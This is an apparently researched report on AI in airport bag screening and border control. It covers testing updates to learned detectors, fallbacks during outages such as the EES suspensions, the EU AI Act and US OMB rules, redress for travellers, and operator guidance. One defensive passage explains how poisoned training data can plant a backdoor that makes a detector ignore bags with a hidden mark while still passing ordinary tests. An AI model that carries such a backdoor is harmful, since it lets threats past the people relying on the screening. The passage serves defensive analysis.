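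A more recent case shows how a change in procedure can make unchanged equipment less effective. In 2025, TSA began allowing passengers to keep their shoes on. The inspector general's undercover testers then questioned whether the equipment could detect threats hidden in footwear, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. The inspector general considered one finding so urgent that on 26 August 2025 he sent the homeland security secretary a "Seven-Day Letter", a notice calling for swift correction. According to a 2026 congressional press release on Capitol Releases, it was unclear whether the department had taken any action. The release is partisan and the finding is classified, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the weakness was. But a covert test improves security only if someone has to respond to it by a set date and has the authority to restore the old procedure in the meantime.

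### Controlling changes to learned software

Approval applies to a specific configuration, so someone must decide how much of the laboratory testing to repeat for each new software version. An engineer who changes one rule in conventional software can often work out which results it will affect. But retraining a neural network changes most of the numbers inside it, and nobody can tell by reading them which threats the new version will miss.

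Changes other than a new version can also be reasons to retest. The shoes policy, for example, changed what the body scanners had to examine without altering their software. The table lists a suggested minimum check for several kinds of change.

| Change | What could go wrong | Minimum check |
|---|---|---|
| Developers retrain the model | It misses threats that the old version found | Run both versions on all stored threat images |
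| The operator changes the threshold | One error rate improves and the other worsens | Recalculate both rates from stored scores |
| An engineer replaces an X-ray part | The software receives slightly different images | Scan the same test bags before and after |
| The agency changes the procedure | Passengers present items that nobody tested | Test those items in the laboratory and covertly |
| Intelligence identifies a new threat | The old test no longer covers likely attacks | Test the installed version on the new threat |

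The first of these checks, regression testing, is important because a better average can hide lost detections. Suppose the old version detects 1,900 of 2,000 stored threat images and the new one detects 1,920. The new version's detection rate is one percentage point higher, but it may have gained 80 detections and lost 60, and all 60 may show the same type of ceramic knife. An attacker with that knife would then have a much better chance of getting it through. A reviewer should therefore see a list of the lost detections, grouped by type, and reject any version that falls below the minimum detection rate for any type.

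The developers must not train on these test images. Keeping the set secret for years is difficult, because developers learn a little about its contents whenever a version fails. The laboratory can reduce this problem by adding freshly packed bags to each test.

After the regression test, an agency can run the new version in the background at a few airports while the old one still makes the decisions. Both versions analyse the same bags, and officers review the images where the two versions disagree. If an airport screens 20,000 bags a day and the versions disagree on 1 percent, officers have 200 images a day to review. They can learn within days whether the new version will cause too many false alarms.

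A background trial is a good way to find practical problems, but it reveals much less about missed threats. At the American rate of 3.2 detected guns per million bags, an airport that screens about 20,000 bags a day finds one gun about every 16 days, so a month's trial would include about two. A background trial therefore cannot replace tests with known threats.

TSA has released software in stages before. In 2016, it installed an algorithm aimed at a specific threat on a limited number of body scanners, studied the effect on operations and then stopped the rollout. That may well have been the right decision, but according to GAO, the documents TSA provided did not explain how officials had weighed the extra protection against the delays and costs. Without that explanation, officials who face the same threat again will have to weigh them from scratch.

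In 2023, TSA finished a larger update, installing a new body scanner algorithm at about 340 airports. Officials expected it to detect more threats and raise fewer false alarms. To check that it worked as intended, TSA collected data at 20 airports in May and June, as the rollout was finishing. GAO reported that about 25 to 27 percent of passengers received a pat-down, compared with 52 percent in the 2022 assessment. The drop is a large benefit for travellers, but a higher alarm threshold could also have caused it.

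If a new version performs badly, the quickest remedy is to roll back to the previous one. For this to work, the old version has to remain approved and available, and staff must know who can order the rollback and how to confirm that every machine has reverted. A rollback has a drawback if the update was meant to detect a new explosive, because it restores the old weakness. An agency may then prefer to keep the update and add hand searches until developers have corrected the fault. Sometimes there is no better version to return to, and regulators have to restrict what the machine may screen, as they did with Europe's C3 scanners.

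Updates also give outsiders access to the machines. The September 2026 report on CAT-2 found that a contractor could copy passengers' identity documents during troubleshooting and system enhancements without TSA tracking it, according to Biometric Update. The finding concerns privacy, and there is no indication that anyone tampered with the matching software. But an agency with this gap in oversight would also do well to check what software contractors install.

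### Slow standards and fast updates

These precautions take time, and American screening equipment already changes slowly. New detection standards took two to seven years to reach airports in GAO's sample. As of August 2019, all fully deployed machines met standards TSA had approved in 2012 or earlier, and the bottled liquid scanners met one from 2006. For each technology, TSA had approved two or three newer standards that no installed machine was yet required to meet.

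Technical limits caused some of the delay. In 2016, TSA approved two standards for body scanners that the manufacturer still could not meet three years later. TSA publishes such standards partly to give manufacturers research targets, so an unmet standard does not always mean that officials neglected a known weakness. In other cases, officials decided that existing machines already had most of the required abilities, or that a different machine would soon replace them.

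Changes delivered as software were not always quick. For one trace detection standard, new software for existing machines took four years with one manufacturer and seven with another. For body scanners, TSA approved a standard in January 2012, began installing equipment that met it in October 2014 and finished in September 2017. A month of regression tests would have lengthened that 68-month process by about 1.5 percent. An agency would save more time by shortening purchasing and installation than by skipping tests.

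Machine learning could shorten development, since a company can retrain a model within weeks of receiving images of a new threat. But rapid updates are also risky, because a faulty one can introduce the same weakness into every scanner in the country overnight, whereas a worn part affects only one scanner. An attacker who discovered the weakness could exploit it at any airport.

How long an agency should test an update depends on why it needs the update. If intelligence points to an attack with an explosive that current machines miss, there may be time for only a few days of testing, and officers can search more bags by hand while they watch the new version closely. If the update is mainly meant to shorten queues, passengers lose little by waiting two months for a thorough test. An agency could agree on both procedures with its laboratory in advance, so that the faster one is ready before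 an emergency.

### When the system stops working

A system can also fail by becoming unavailable. The operator can then let people through without the check (failing open), stop everyone (failing closed), or replace the automatic check with another, usually a manual one (a fallback).

Failing open is hard to defend for bag screening, because one unscreened bag could destroy an aircraft. Failing closed keeps a bomb off the aircraft but leaves a growing crowd in front of the checkpoint, which is also a target. Manual searches avoid both problems only if there are enough officers to do them. If each search takes three minutes (an invented figure), replacing a scanner that handles 450 bags an hour would take about 23 officers. Few airports have that many on standby, so a realistic plan would use spare scanners and tell airlines to hold passengers back.

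When a border gate fails, the obvious fallback is for an officer to check passports by hand. This may be less secure as well as slower, since the Sydney passport officers accepted far more false photographs than Frontex would allow a gate to accept. Staff who rarely do manual checks may also need practice before they take over a full arrivals hall.

Europe faced this choice when it introduced the Entry/Exit System. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/1534* (2025) allowed countries to introduce the system gradually over 180 days from October 2025. During that time, they could suspend it at a border crossing if the central system, a national system or the connection between them failed, or if exceptional traffic made waiting times excessive. Officers recorded nothing in the system during a full suspension, while in a partial one they still created a digital record but took no fingerprints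 or photographs.

Officers also continued to stamp passports throughout the system's introduction, which gave them a second record to fall back on. Under the regulation, the stamp counts if the system holds no data on a traveller, but a file with biometric data overrides a stamp that conflicts with it.

This arrangement kept borders working, but the missing data had lasting effects. Officers could not rely on the system's automatic calculation of a visitor's remaining stay, because an unrecorded exit would make someone who had left on time look like an overstayer. Frontex could not use the data for risk analysis either. Some of the special precautions remain in force for five years and 180 days, because incomplete records from the system's introduction can stay in the database for five years. Even a short outage may therefore affect decisions about a traveller long afterwards.

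Countries used the suspension option quite heavily. Lisbon suspended biometric checks for three months at the beginning of 2026 after travellers waited up to seven hours, according to Biometric Update's *EU countries allowed temporary suspension of EES after rollout complete in April*. The system became compulsory at every crossing on 10 April. The next day, Lisbon, Porto and Faro stopped collecting biometric data in the morning and resumed in the afternoon. Elsewhere, collection continued and people missed flights. Only 34 of 156 passengers boarded one flight from Milan to Manchester, according to Biometric Update's *EES rollout triggers delays, biometric suspensions at EU airports*.

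After 10 April, the rules allowed only partial suspension when waiting times were excessive. This option lasted 90 days, with an automatic 60-day extension if fewer than 80 percent of the files created during the introduction contained biometric data. Countries could suspend collection until 6 September, exactly 150 days, so the share was presumably below 80 percent. In August, *EES faces more operational constraints at checkpoints* (Macdonald, 2026) reported that authorities still had to switch the system off when too many travellers arrived.

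At least nine countries, including France, Germany and Italy, reportedly received informal approval to keep suspending biometric collection past the deadline, with no new end date, according to Biometric Update's *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks*. Software errors had prevented some biometric data from reaching the system, and officers in some countries could not open travellers' files.

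Queues grow quickly when passengers arrive faster than border control can process them, as at Brussels Airport. UA.News' *Commissioner Brunner calls for airport queues to be eliminated by Christmas* reports that, according to a spokesperson for the Belgian interior minister, border control there could process 500 to 600 non-Schengen passengers an hour, while nearly 3,500 arrived between 6:00 and 10:00 on busy days. If passengers arrive evenly, between 1,100 and 1,500 are still waiting at 10:00, and the last of them waits roughly two to three hours. With police at all 12 desks, each passenger takes 72 to 86 seconds. Officials are tempted to skip fingerprinting because cutting that time to 49 seconds would prevent the queue from forming.

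Accounts of the overall delays differ. Associations of airports and airlines said in October 2026 that queues regularly exceeded two hours and could reach five at peak times. In a survey by Abta, a British travel association, half of the travellers who had used the system waited less than 30 minutes, and 87 percent were delayed by less than an hour. Both accounts appear in Biometric Update's *Airlines, airports demand overhaul of EU biometric border checks*. Both can be true, because a few very bad mornings hardly affect an average, but plans for suspension have to deal with those mornings.

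The two industry associations want a permanent right to suspend biometric registration when waits become excessive. Later in the autumn, a group of more than 80 tourism organisations asked for permission to suspend it until the operational problems were solved, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Europa wciąż niegotowa na EES*. The group blamed unreliable equipment and shortages of staff and space, and noted that only two countries had introduced the app for registering in advance.

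A permanent right to partial suspension would be sensible if it came with limits. Officers still check passports during a partial suspension, so the border is not left completely open. Suspension most helps people whose passports look valid but belong to someone else. They can also predict when it is likely, because the busiest summer Saturdays are well known. Border police could reduce that advantage by taking fingerprints from a random share of travellers even when the queue is long.

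Officials also need to know what they lose by suspending the system. Magnus Brunner, the European commissioner responsible, said that it had recorded nearly 230 million entries and exits and that about 80,000 people had been refused entry, 2,000 of them as possible security threats. He did not say how many of those 2,000 were caught only by a face or fingerprint match and would have passed an ordinary passport and database check. That number would be the best available measure of the loss.

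## What the law requires

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, treats bag scanners and border gates very differently. Most of its duties apply to systems classed as high-risk. A system can be classed this way because it is part of a product already covered by the EU rules listed in Annex I, or because its maker intends it for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as border control.

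For high-risk systems, Articles 8 to 15 of the EU AI Act require risk management, suitable training data, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for users, human oversight, and adequate accuracy and security. Other articles give duties to the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus changed the Act's timetable and many of its details (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026).

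### A bag-screening algorithm

The Act applies directly to AI in products covered by Section A of Annex I, such as toys and lifts. Section B lists laws on aviation, cars, ships and trains, including Regulation 300/2008, under which the Commission approves airport security equipment. For high-risk AI in products covered by Section B, only Article 6(1), a new Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 apply. None of these sets technical requirements for scanners.

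Article 102 works indirectly, by amending Regulation 300/2008. When the Commission writes detailed rules on the approval and use of security equipment that contains AI, it must take Articles 8 to 15 into account. This duty has applied since 27 July 2026, but it is weak. The Commission could consider the article on training data, decide that its existing tests are enough, and change nothing. Because the detailed performance standards are unpublished, outsiders might not be able to tell whether it had considered the article at all.

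The Omnibus treats machinery more strictly than aviation security. It moved machinery from Section A to Section B, but ordered the Commission to write AI requirements for machines, to apply by 2 August 2028. Those requirements must reflect the Act's articles on quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Aviation security has no equivalent deadline, and Article 102 covers only Articles 8 to 15. A maker of AI-controlled factory equipment will therefore have a legal duty, derived from the AI Act, to monitor its product in service, while a maker of bomb-detection software may not.

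One reasonable argument for leaving equipment to sector rules is that the officials who approve scanners know far more about explosives than a general AI regulator would. Another is that two approval systems could lead to conflicting instructions. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, the sector laws will incorporate matching requirements "in due course". Until they do, the security of bag-screening software depends on the older approval process.

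A vendor might also claim that its software is not high-risk. The Omnibus narrowed the meaning of "safety component" to exclude systems used solely for convenience, efficiency or automation, and vendors sell alarm-only viewing to shorten queues. The argument should fail, because the same law includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. A lawyer could still dispute whether ECAC testing and the EU Stamp amount to the third-party assessment that Article 6(1) also requires. The answer makes little difference, because bag screening does not appear in Annex III and Article 102 covers AI in security equipment whether or not it is high-risk.

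Article 60a may have more practical effect. It lets a member state permit real-world trials of AI in Section B products if the state first adopts a framework and notifies the Commission. The developer and the national authority must agree on a test plan, and the trial must follow the relevant aviation security rules. A European airport could use this route for a trial like the one SeeTrue described at Nashville, but only if its government offers it.

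### A one-to-one passport gate

Annex III covers four kinds of AI in migration and border control: lie detectors and similar tools, systems that assess the risk a person poses, systems that help examine visa, residence and asylum applications, and systems for "detecting, recognising or identifying" people. The last category excludes the verification of travel documents. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* explains the four kinds with examples.

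The exceptions depend on what a system is used for. According to the Commission, software that looks for morphed photographs is outside the identification category when it is used only to verify a travel document. If a consulate uses the same software while deciding whether someone is eligible for a visa, it is high-risk because it is part of examining the application.

How the Act classifies passport gates is less clear. It defines biometric verification as an automated one-to-one comparison, and biometric identification as a comparison with people's data stored in a database. Both definitions appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. The general biometrics entry in Annex III expressly excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be, but the entry on borders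 has no such exception.

A manufacturer could argue that a gate does not identify anyone, because it only checks that the traveller matches the photograph in the chip, and that this check completes the inspection of the document. An opponent could answer that comparing faces is a way of recognising a person, and that the Commission's examples of document checks cover inks, signatures, chips and morphs but not live faces. The manufacturer's reading is probably better, because the Act carefully separates verification from identification elsewhere.

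But that reading applies only to a gate that does nothing else. The Commission counts live facial recognition at a crossing point as high-risk when it compares camera images with templates in connected systems and returns identity hits. A gate that also searches a watchlist, or checks a database for the traveller under another name, would therefore be high-risk. Adding one such search to an existing gate could make the full set of duties apply, even if the camera and matching algorithm stayed the same.

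### A traveller risk score

Suppose software combines a traveller's history, travel patterns and watchlist matches into a score that border guards use to choose whom to question. The Commission classes a nearly identical example as high-risk.

Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems from the high-risk category if they perform only narrow or preparatory tasks. The exemption can cover software that sorts a case file into fixed categories or transcribes an interview. Risk scores do not qualify because they influence how officers treat a particular person.

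An agency cannot avoid the rule by dividing the system in two. In another of the Commission's examples, one program calculates overstay rates by route and season, and a simple rule engine applies those rates to named travellers. Neither is high-risk alone, because the first produces only statistics and the second is not AI, but together they are high-risk when used to flag individuals. A system that flags a vehicle for technical inspection after an unusually long journey is outside this category as long as the flag implies nothing about the driver, even if guards then routinely check the passengers.

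The agency would have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using the score, although the Omnibus lets it reuse relevant parts of its data protection assessment. It would also have to tell travellers that it uses such a system. Other law may be stricter. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case about airline passenger records, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that authorities may not use self-learning systems that change their own assessment criteria without human review.

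| System | Position under the AI Act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Bag-screening algorithm | Annex I, Section B | None directly; the Commission must take Articles 8 to 15 into account in sector rules |
| Gate that only compares a face with the passport chip | Probably outside the high-risk class, but disputable | General rules, including data protection law |
| Gate that also searches a watchlist | High-risk under Annex III | Full high-risk duties |
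| Traveller risk score | High-risk under Annex III, with no use of the filter | Full high-risk duties, including a rights assessment |

The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security. If an intelligence service ran the risk score solely for its own purposes, none of these duties would apply. A border agency that used the same score for ordinary immigration checks could not rely on this exclusion, because the agency's use would not be exclusively for national security.

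### When two people must confirm a match

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely (European Commission, *Article 14*). They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, though awareness alone is a weak safeguard.

The Act adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, as a watchlist camera does. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule does not cover one-to-one gates, which compare a traveller only with their own travel document.

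The two people may come from the same organisation, and one of them may be the system's operator, according to a recital quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Automatic logs of their separate decisions can be enough to prove that they did the checks.

The two-person rule does not apply to border control, migration, asylum or law enforcement where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A border agency therefore needs a legal basis to exempt itself, and a staff shortage alone is not enough. An airport company that used the same camera to keep banned customers out of its shops could not use the exemption.

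Whether the rule is disproportionate depends heavily on the length of the list. In the earlier example of an airport with 100,000 travellers a day, a list of 1,000 people produced about 100 false matches a day. If each confirmation takes one minute, the second check adds an hour and 40 minutes of work a day. That is hard to call disproportionate when the alternative is to question innocent people on one officer's judgement. With 100,000 people on the list, there would be 9,500 false matches a day, and the second check would take 158 hours, or about 20 full shifts. An agency facing that workload would do better to shorten the list or raise the threshold than to drop the second check.

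### A closed register and a long wait

Providers of most Annex III systems must register them in a public EU database. Under Article 49, border, migration and law enforcement systems are instead registered in a secure section, which contains less information and is open only to the Commission and certain national authorities. The Omnibus kept this arrangement but shortened the entries for systems whose providers rely on the Article 6(3) filter, although outsiders would most want to check the provider's reasoning in those cases.

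The Omnibus also postponed the main high-risk duties, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Duties for Annex III systems moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I systems moved by a year, to 2 August 2028. The Annex I date matters little for bag scanners, because most of the postponed duties will never apply to them directly.

Components of the large EU databases listed in Annex X, such as the Schengen Information System, have longer to comply, until 31 December 2030, if they entered service before 2 August 2027, according to a presentation by eu-LISA (2024). artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex X* reproduces the list. The original Act set this deadline, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), and the Omnibus did not change it.

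| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| New Annex III system, such as a traveller risk score | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex III system for public authorities, first supplied before that date and not significantly redesigned | 2 August 2030 |
| Component of a large EU database, in service before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |

Under these dates, a component added later can have an earlier deadline. A face-matching component added to one of the databases in July 2027 has until the end of 2030 to comply. One added in October 2027 misses the database cutoff but still predates the December rules, so it must comply five months sooner, by August 2030.

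The middle row could also discourage improvements. The extra time applies to a whole model of equipment, so a border agency can keep buying units of an old design after December 2027 if at least one was lawfully on the market before then. The extra time ends if the design changes significantly. The Official Journal of the European Union does not make clear whether retraining a neural network counts as a significant change. If retraining counts, an agency that follows Grother's advice to replace its matching software regularly would have to meet the full duties earlier than one that keeps an outdated algorithm.

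### The American rules for high-impact AI

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act for these systems. Federal agencies instead follow a 2025 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. Under the memorandum, AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety.

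Before using a high-impact AI system, an agency must test it in conditions that resemble its real use and write an impact assessment covering the expected benefits, the quality of the data and the likely harms. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor its performance and train its operators. It must also provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, give affected people a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place for existing systems, and were to stop using any that did not comply.

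An agency's chief AI officer may waive a requirement for a particular system only if the officer concludes that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB and publish a summary. The memorandum does not cover national security systems.

Whether software counts as high-impact depends largely on what "principal basis" means. At a CAT-2 reader, TSA could say that the officer makes the decision and the face match only informs it. But if officers seldom overrule a match, the match in effect determines most outcomes. The issue is clearer in bag screening, where a switch to alarm-only viewing makes the software the only basis for clearing most bags. A change of procedure could therefore make software high-impact even if the software itself stays the same.

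Agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. The Department of Homeland Security's 2025 inventory includes Mobile Fortify, a phone app that officers use to photograph a person's face and search government records. Customs and Border Protection and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) both listed it as high-impact and already deployed. ICE reported that its monitoring arrangements were still in development and its impact assessment was still to be done. ICE was therefore using face recognition on people before it had finished assessing how the system might harm them. This does not prove a breach, because the compliance deadline had not passed when the department published the inventory.

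A new administration can also replace the memorandum without a vote in Congress, and a traveller probably cannot sue an agency merely for ignoring it.

### The British position

Britain has no general AI statute, so border and airport systems come under older laws on data protection, equality and human rights. The most useful precedent is *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), in which the Court of Appeal found the force's use of live face recognition unlawful, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras.

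The police had also failed to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential for commercial reasons. The judges accepted that this might be understandable, but held that it did not release the police from their own duty under equality law. British courts would probably apply the same reasoning to a border agency that buys face-matching software. The agency can meet the duty without seeing the training data if it runs its own tests of the software on people from different groups.

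Data protection law, as amended in 2025, adds safeguards for significant decisions taken without meaningful human involvement. People can make representations, ask for a human to intervene and contest the decision, though national security exemptions can limit these rights.

### Redress for a traveller who was wrongly flagged

Officers clear most false alarms on the spot, so there is no formal decision to appeal. A right to challenge the software six months later would also do little for someone who has already missed a flight. Formal redress matters more when the error can recur or leads to a refusal of entry.

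In the United States, a traveller who is repeatedly stopped can apply to the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program. The program can issue a redress number, which the traveller adds to future bookings so that the airline check can distinguish her from someone with a similar name. This works well when a name search confuses two people, but it helps much less when a traveller's face resembles one on a watchlist, because a redress number does not change the face-matching score.

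Redress is harder for people who are themselves on the No Fly List. For years the US government would neither confirm nor deny that someone was on it. After a federal court found the redress procedure inadequate in 2014, the government began telling US citizens and permanent residents who had been refused boarding whether they were on the list. It may also give those who are listed an unclassified summary of the reasons, but the summary can leave out the evidence they most need to rebut.

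In the EU, Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on an Annex III system significantly harms them. They can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right would therefore cover a person refused entry after a high risk score, but not a passenger stopped because of a bag alarm. EU or national law can restrict it. According to a recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, border and migration AI should also comply with the Visa Code, under which people can appeal a visa refusal.

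A traveller can use these rights only if she knows that software was involved. If an officer merely asks a few extra questions, she may never learn that a score prompted them, and the public register will not help her find out. Even if she does learn of it, "the system assessed you as high-risk" gives her little to contest. In its 2022 judgment, the Court of Justice warned that opaque AI could make it impossible to understand why a program had flagged someone, and so deprive that person of an effective remedy. The Court also noted that human review in 2018 and 2019 found that at least five of every six people flagged by automated checks of passenger records had been flagged wrongly.

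A public body that protects fundamental rights, such as a national equality body, may be able to obtain information that a traveller cannot. Under Article 77, as amended by the Omnibus, the body can ask the authority that supervises the AI system for documents it needs for its work. The authority must provide access without undue delay, if necessary by obtaining them from the provider or the border agency. An equality body could use this power to check whether false match rates differ between groups, which no individual complaint would reveal, but it would need staff able to interpret the results.

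### What critics and security agencies argue

Civil-liberties critics can point out that the exemptions are concentrated where people have the least power. Travellers cannot choose a different border, and foreign visitors cannot vote for the government that runs it. Border systems have a register closed to the public, a possible exemption from the two-person check and, for the large databases, the longest deadline in the Act. Each may be defensible alone, but a woman whom a camera wrongly matches to a wanted person may be affected by all of them at once. If she belongs to a group with a high false match rate, she may be wrongly matched again at the next airport. The agency may record each stop as a routine check and never count it as an error.

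Security agencies can reply that a missed attack does far more harm than a few minutes' delay. Detailed explanations would help a careful attacker more than an innocent traveller, because the attacker could apply several times, compare the answers and learn which details raise his score. Agencies can also argue that without software, officers would have to make these decisions, and officers also make many mistakes that they cannot reliably explain. Errors would continue without the software, and there would be no logs with which to study them.

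The agencies' case for secrecy is convincing for watchlist names, thresholds and the exact weight of each factor in a score. It does not justify hiding a system's existence from the people it assesses, or withholding its error rates from an equality body. NIST already publishes such rates for named face recognition algorithms, and the agencies have not shown that attackers benefit. The critics' case for disclosure is strongest for this kind of information. It is weaker where it would require a full explanation for every extra question an officer asks, because these explanations would lengthen the queue for everyone, including the people stopped by mistake.

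## What guidance for these settings would need to cover

The AI Act leaves others to set error limits, and most of its duties do not apply to bag scanners. Suppose an airport manager wants software to choose which X-ray images screeners see, instead of showing them every image. Even if the law allows this, she still has to find out how many extra misses are acceptable, how much testing is enough, and what to do when the software changes or stops working. She will probably look for the answers in published guidance.

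None of the four sources discussed here is a standard for threat detectors, so a gap in one of them is not necessarily a fault. Holden and colleagues wrote their guidebook for US airports, which mostly leave passenger screening to TSA but screen their own workers. *A Practitioner's Guide to Safe & Compliant AI Solutions in Airport Operations* (Airport Intelligence and Jetpack.AI, 2026), commissioned by a committee of ACI EUROPE, mainly concerns the airside, where aircraft park and crews service them. *Statement 28* is part of the Australian government's criteria for testing AI in its agencies. *Operationalizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and Ji, 2026), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, collects more than 1,200 resources on adopting AI.

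### What existing guidance lets an operator decide

The table puts the manager's questions to the three documents that set out requirements or advice for operators of particular systems.

| Question | Holden and colleagues | *A Practitioner's Guide* | *Statement 28* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the error limit? | Airports set their own benchmarks for detection and false alarms | Airports set measurable thresholds before a trial | No figure |
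| How much evidence is enough? | Pilots, simulated attacks and tests on different groups, with no sample size | Airports fix the criteria for success before a trial | Stress tests over "an extended period" |
| When may a human be removed? | Never, for critical security decisions | Airports define where human responsibility ends and the machine's begins | Outside this statement's subject |
| What happens after an update? | Airports review and approve it, and reassess the system at least yearly | The change must pass an approval gate, with a way to roll it back | Outside this statement's subject |
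| What is the fallback? | Airports check that staff can continue without the system | A critical system without one should not go ahead | Agencies test how the system fails |

An airport that follows any of these documents will have to choose its own error limit. Holden and colleagues suggest writing the vendor's promised "accuracy rate" into the contract, with penalties for falling short. They give an example figure for uptime (99.9 percent) but none for accuracy. Overall accuracy would also be a poor contract term, because if one bag in a million holds a threat, a scanner that never raises an alarm is right 99.9999 percent of the time.

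The guidebook's rule on human involvement is firmer. It calls a human in the loop "non-negotiable" for critical security decisions. Under alarm-only viewing, a person reviews every alarm but doesn't see the bags that the software clears. The rule therefore forbids alarm-only viewing if clearing a bag is a critical decision, and puts no limit on it otherwise. The guidebook does not settle which reading is right, so one airport could use alarm-only viewing and another could ban it, with both following the guidebook faithfully.

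*A Practitioner's Guide* is most useful on when to abandon a project. It recommends that airports set conditions for stopping as well as for continuing, and treats the lack of a workable fallback for a critical system as a "blocking issue". It also recommends checking regularly whether staff have begun to let a decision-support system make the decisions. That would help at a document check, where an officer may gradually stop comparing the traveller's face with the photo herself.

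Under *Statement 28* of the Australian criteria, agencies "must" test a system under heavy load, with harmful inputs and with deliberately introduced faults, but only "should" try to attack it. This may suit a system that processes forms, but guidance for checkpoints should make attack testing mandatory.

Crichton and colleagues built on an earlier project that condensed 7,741 recommendations from 52 documents into 258. Their guide links such recommendations to resources on how to carry them out, with an emphasis on generative AI. They describe it as a baseline for any sector and tell readers to look for more specific guidance where it is insufficient. An airport can use it to find testing methods, but a guide for every sector can't reasonably be expected to set an acceptable miss rate for ceramic knives.

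Leaving out such figures is reasonable, because governments keep their detection standards secret and the right limit depends on the threat. But public guidance could still require a named authority to set a limit, and could explain how to test whether a system meets it.

### Requirements that someone can check

Holden and colleagues include a checklist of technical controls, such as a verified manual override for security staff, with a blank space next to each item for the airport to note how it verified the answer. Guidance for checkpoints and borders should specify how to verify each item, because an airport can easily claim to have "human oversight" if nobody specifies what would count as not having it. The table lists a suggested test for each requirement.

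| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| A written list of intended and forbidden uses | Two supervisors separately sort twenty described situations into allowed and forbidden, and agree |
| A miss limit for each type of threat, and a false alarm or false match limit for each group of travellers | Every type and group has its own result, and a missing result counts as a failure |
| A fixed sample size and independent testers | The test plan is older than the first result, the testers' pay does not depend on the outcome, and they report every attempt |
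| Testing by people who try to defeat the system | A skilled team reports its methods, access and time, and someone answers for each successful attack |
| Enough reviewers, with authority to act | Reviewers catch planted errors at normal working speed, and one of them stops the lane in a drill without asking permission |
| Control of changes | An inspector picks a machine at random and finds the approved version and threshold running on it |
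| Stop conditions with numbers | In an unannounced drill, staff return to the fallback within the time allowed |
| Incident reporting with a deadline | An official plants a missed threat and traces how long the report takes to reach other airports |
| Disclosure and redress | A volunteer whom the system repeatedly flags by mistake finds out whom to contact and gets the problem corrected |

Guidance should list forbidden uses, because people find new purposes for equipment they already have. *A Practitioner's Guide* gives the example of cameras that time aircraft servicing. It recommends allowing their use for safety and operational performance but prohibiting covert disciplinary tracking of workers. A bag scanner could similarly be used to help police look for smuggled cash. The officers would want different alarms, and the approved miss rates would no longer describe the lane's performance.

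A face matcher needs limits by age, sex and ancestry, while a bag scanner needs them by what people carry, such as medical equipment, baby food or religious objects. Holden and colleagues recommend counting how often people are flagged, escalated, searched and cleared, and comparing each count with confirmed finds. This could reveal problems that can't be seen from alarm rates alone. For example, if the software flagged two groups equally often but officers opened one group's bags twice as often, retraining the software would not help.

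Some attacks take place before the airport receives the software. *Statement 28* lists poisoned training data and backdoors among them. To create a backdoor, an attacker trains the model to ignore any bag that carries a particular mark. The model can then pass an ordinary test perfectly, because no test bag has the mark. Testing more bags is unlikely to expose this, so guidance should also require records of where the model came from. Holden and colleagues ask vendors for such a record, an "AI bill of materials" that lists the underlying models, the data used to adapt them and any outside software libraries.

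They also recommend a formal way of reporting faults to the vendor. Reporting a missed threat only to the vendor is not enough, because every airport that runs the same version has the same weakness and the vendor has a commercial reason to describe it as minor. A better rule would require the report to go to the approving authority at the same time, and require the authority to warn the other airports within a day.

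The operator should remain responsible for a system's faults even when it bought the system from someone else. Holden and colleagues cite the US Federal Trade Commission's case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used face recognition to catch shoplifters. According to the complaint, the system produced disproportionately many false matches for women and people of colour. The commission pursued Rite Aid as the user of the technology, and poor oversight of vendors was among the failings.

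### One lane moves to alarm-only viewing

Imagine a European airport with a lane that screens 3,000 cabin bags a day. Its APID software has the EU Stamp, and the airport wants screeners to see only the images that the software flags. As in the earlier example with correlated errors, the software misses 5 percent of threats, and a screener who views every image catches 28 percent of the threats it misses.

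Before any trial, the national aviation security authority writes down how much detection the airport may give up. It might allow a loss of two percentage points overall, as long as detection of each listed threat stays at or above its minimum. The authority has to do this first because an airport that has already seen the results and the shorter queue will be tempted to accept whatever loss it measured.

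During the trial, screeners still view every image while the software analyses the same bags. The system adds a fictional threat to one image in every 50, which comes to 60 a day. The software must analyse the image with the threat already in it, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the software would have raised an alarm.

After 17 days, the airport has results for about 1,000 fictional threats. The software has missed 50 of them, and screeners have caught 14 of those 50. Alarm-only viewing would have lowered detection by 1.4 percentage points, which is within the limit. But this estimate is based on only 14 cases, and the true loss could plausibly be from 0.8 to 2.3 points, so the airport has to continue. If the proportions stayed the same after ten weeks and about 4,200 fictional threats, the range would narrow to between 1.1 and 1.8 points, and the authority could be reasonably confident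 that the loss was under two.

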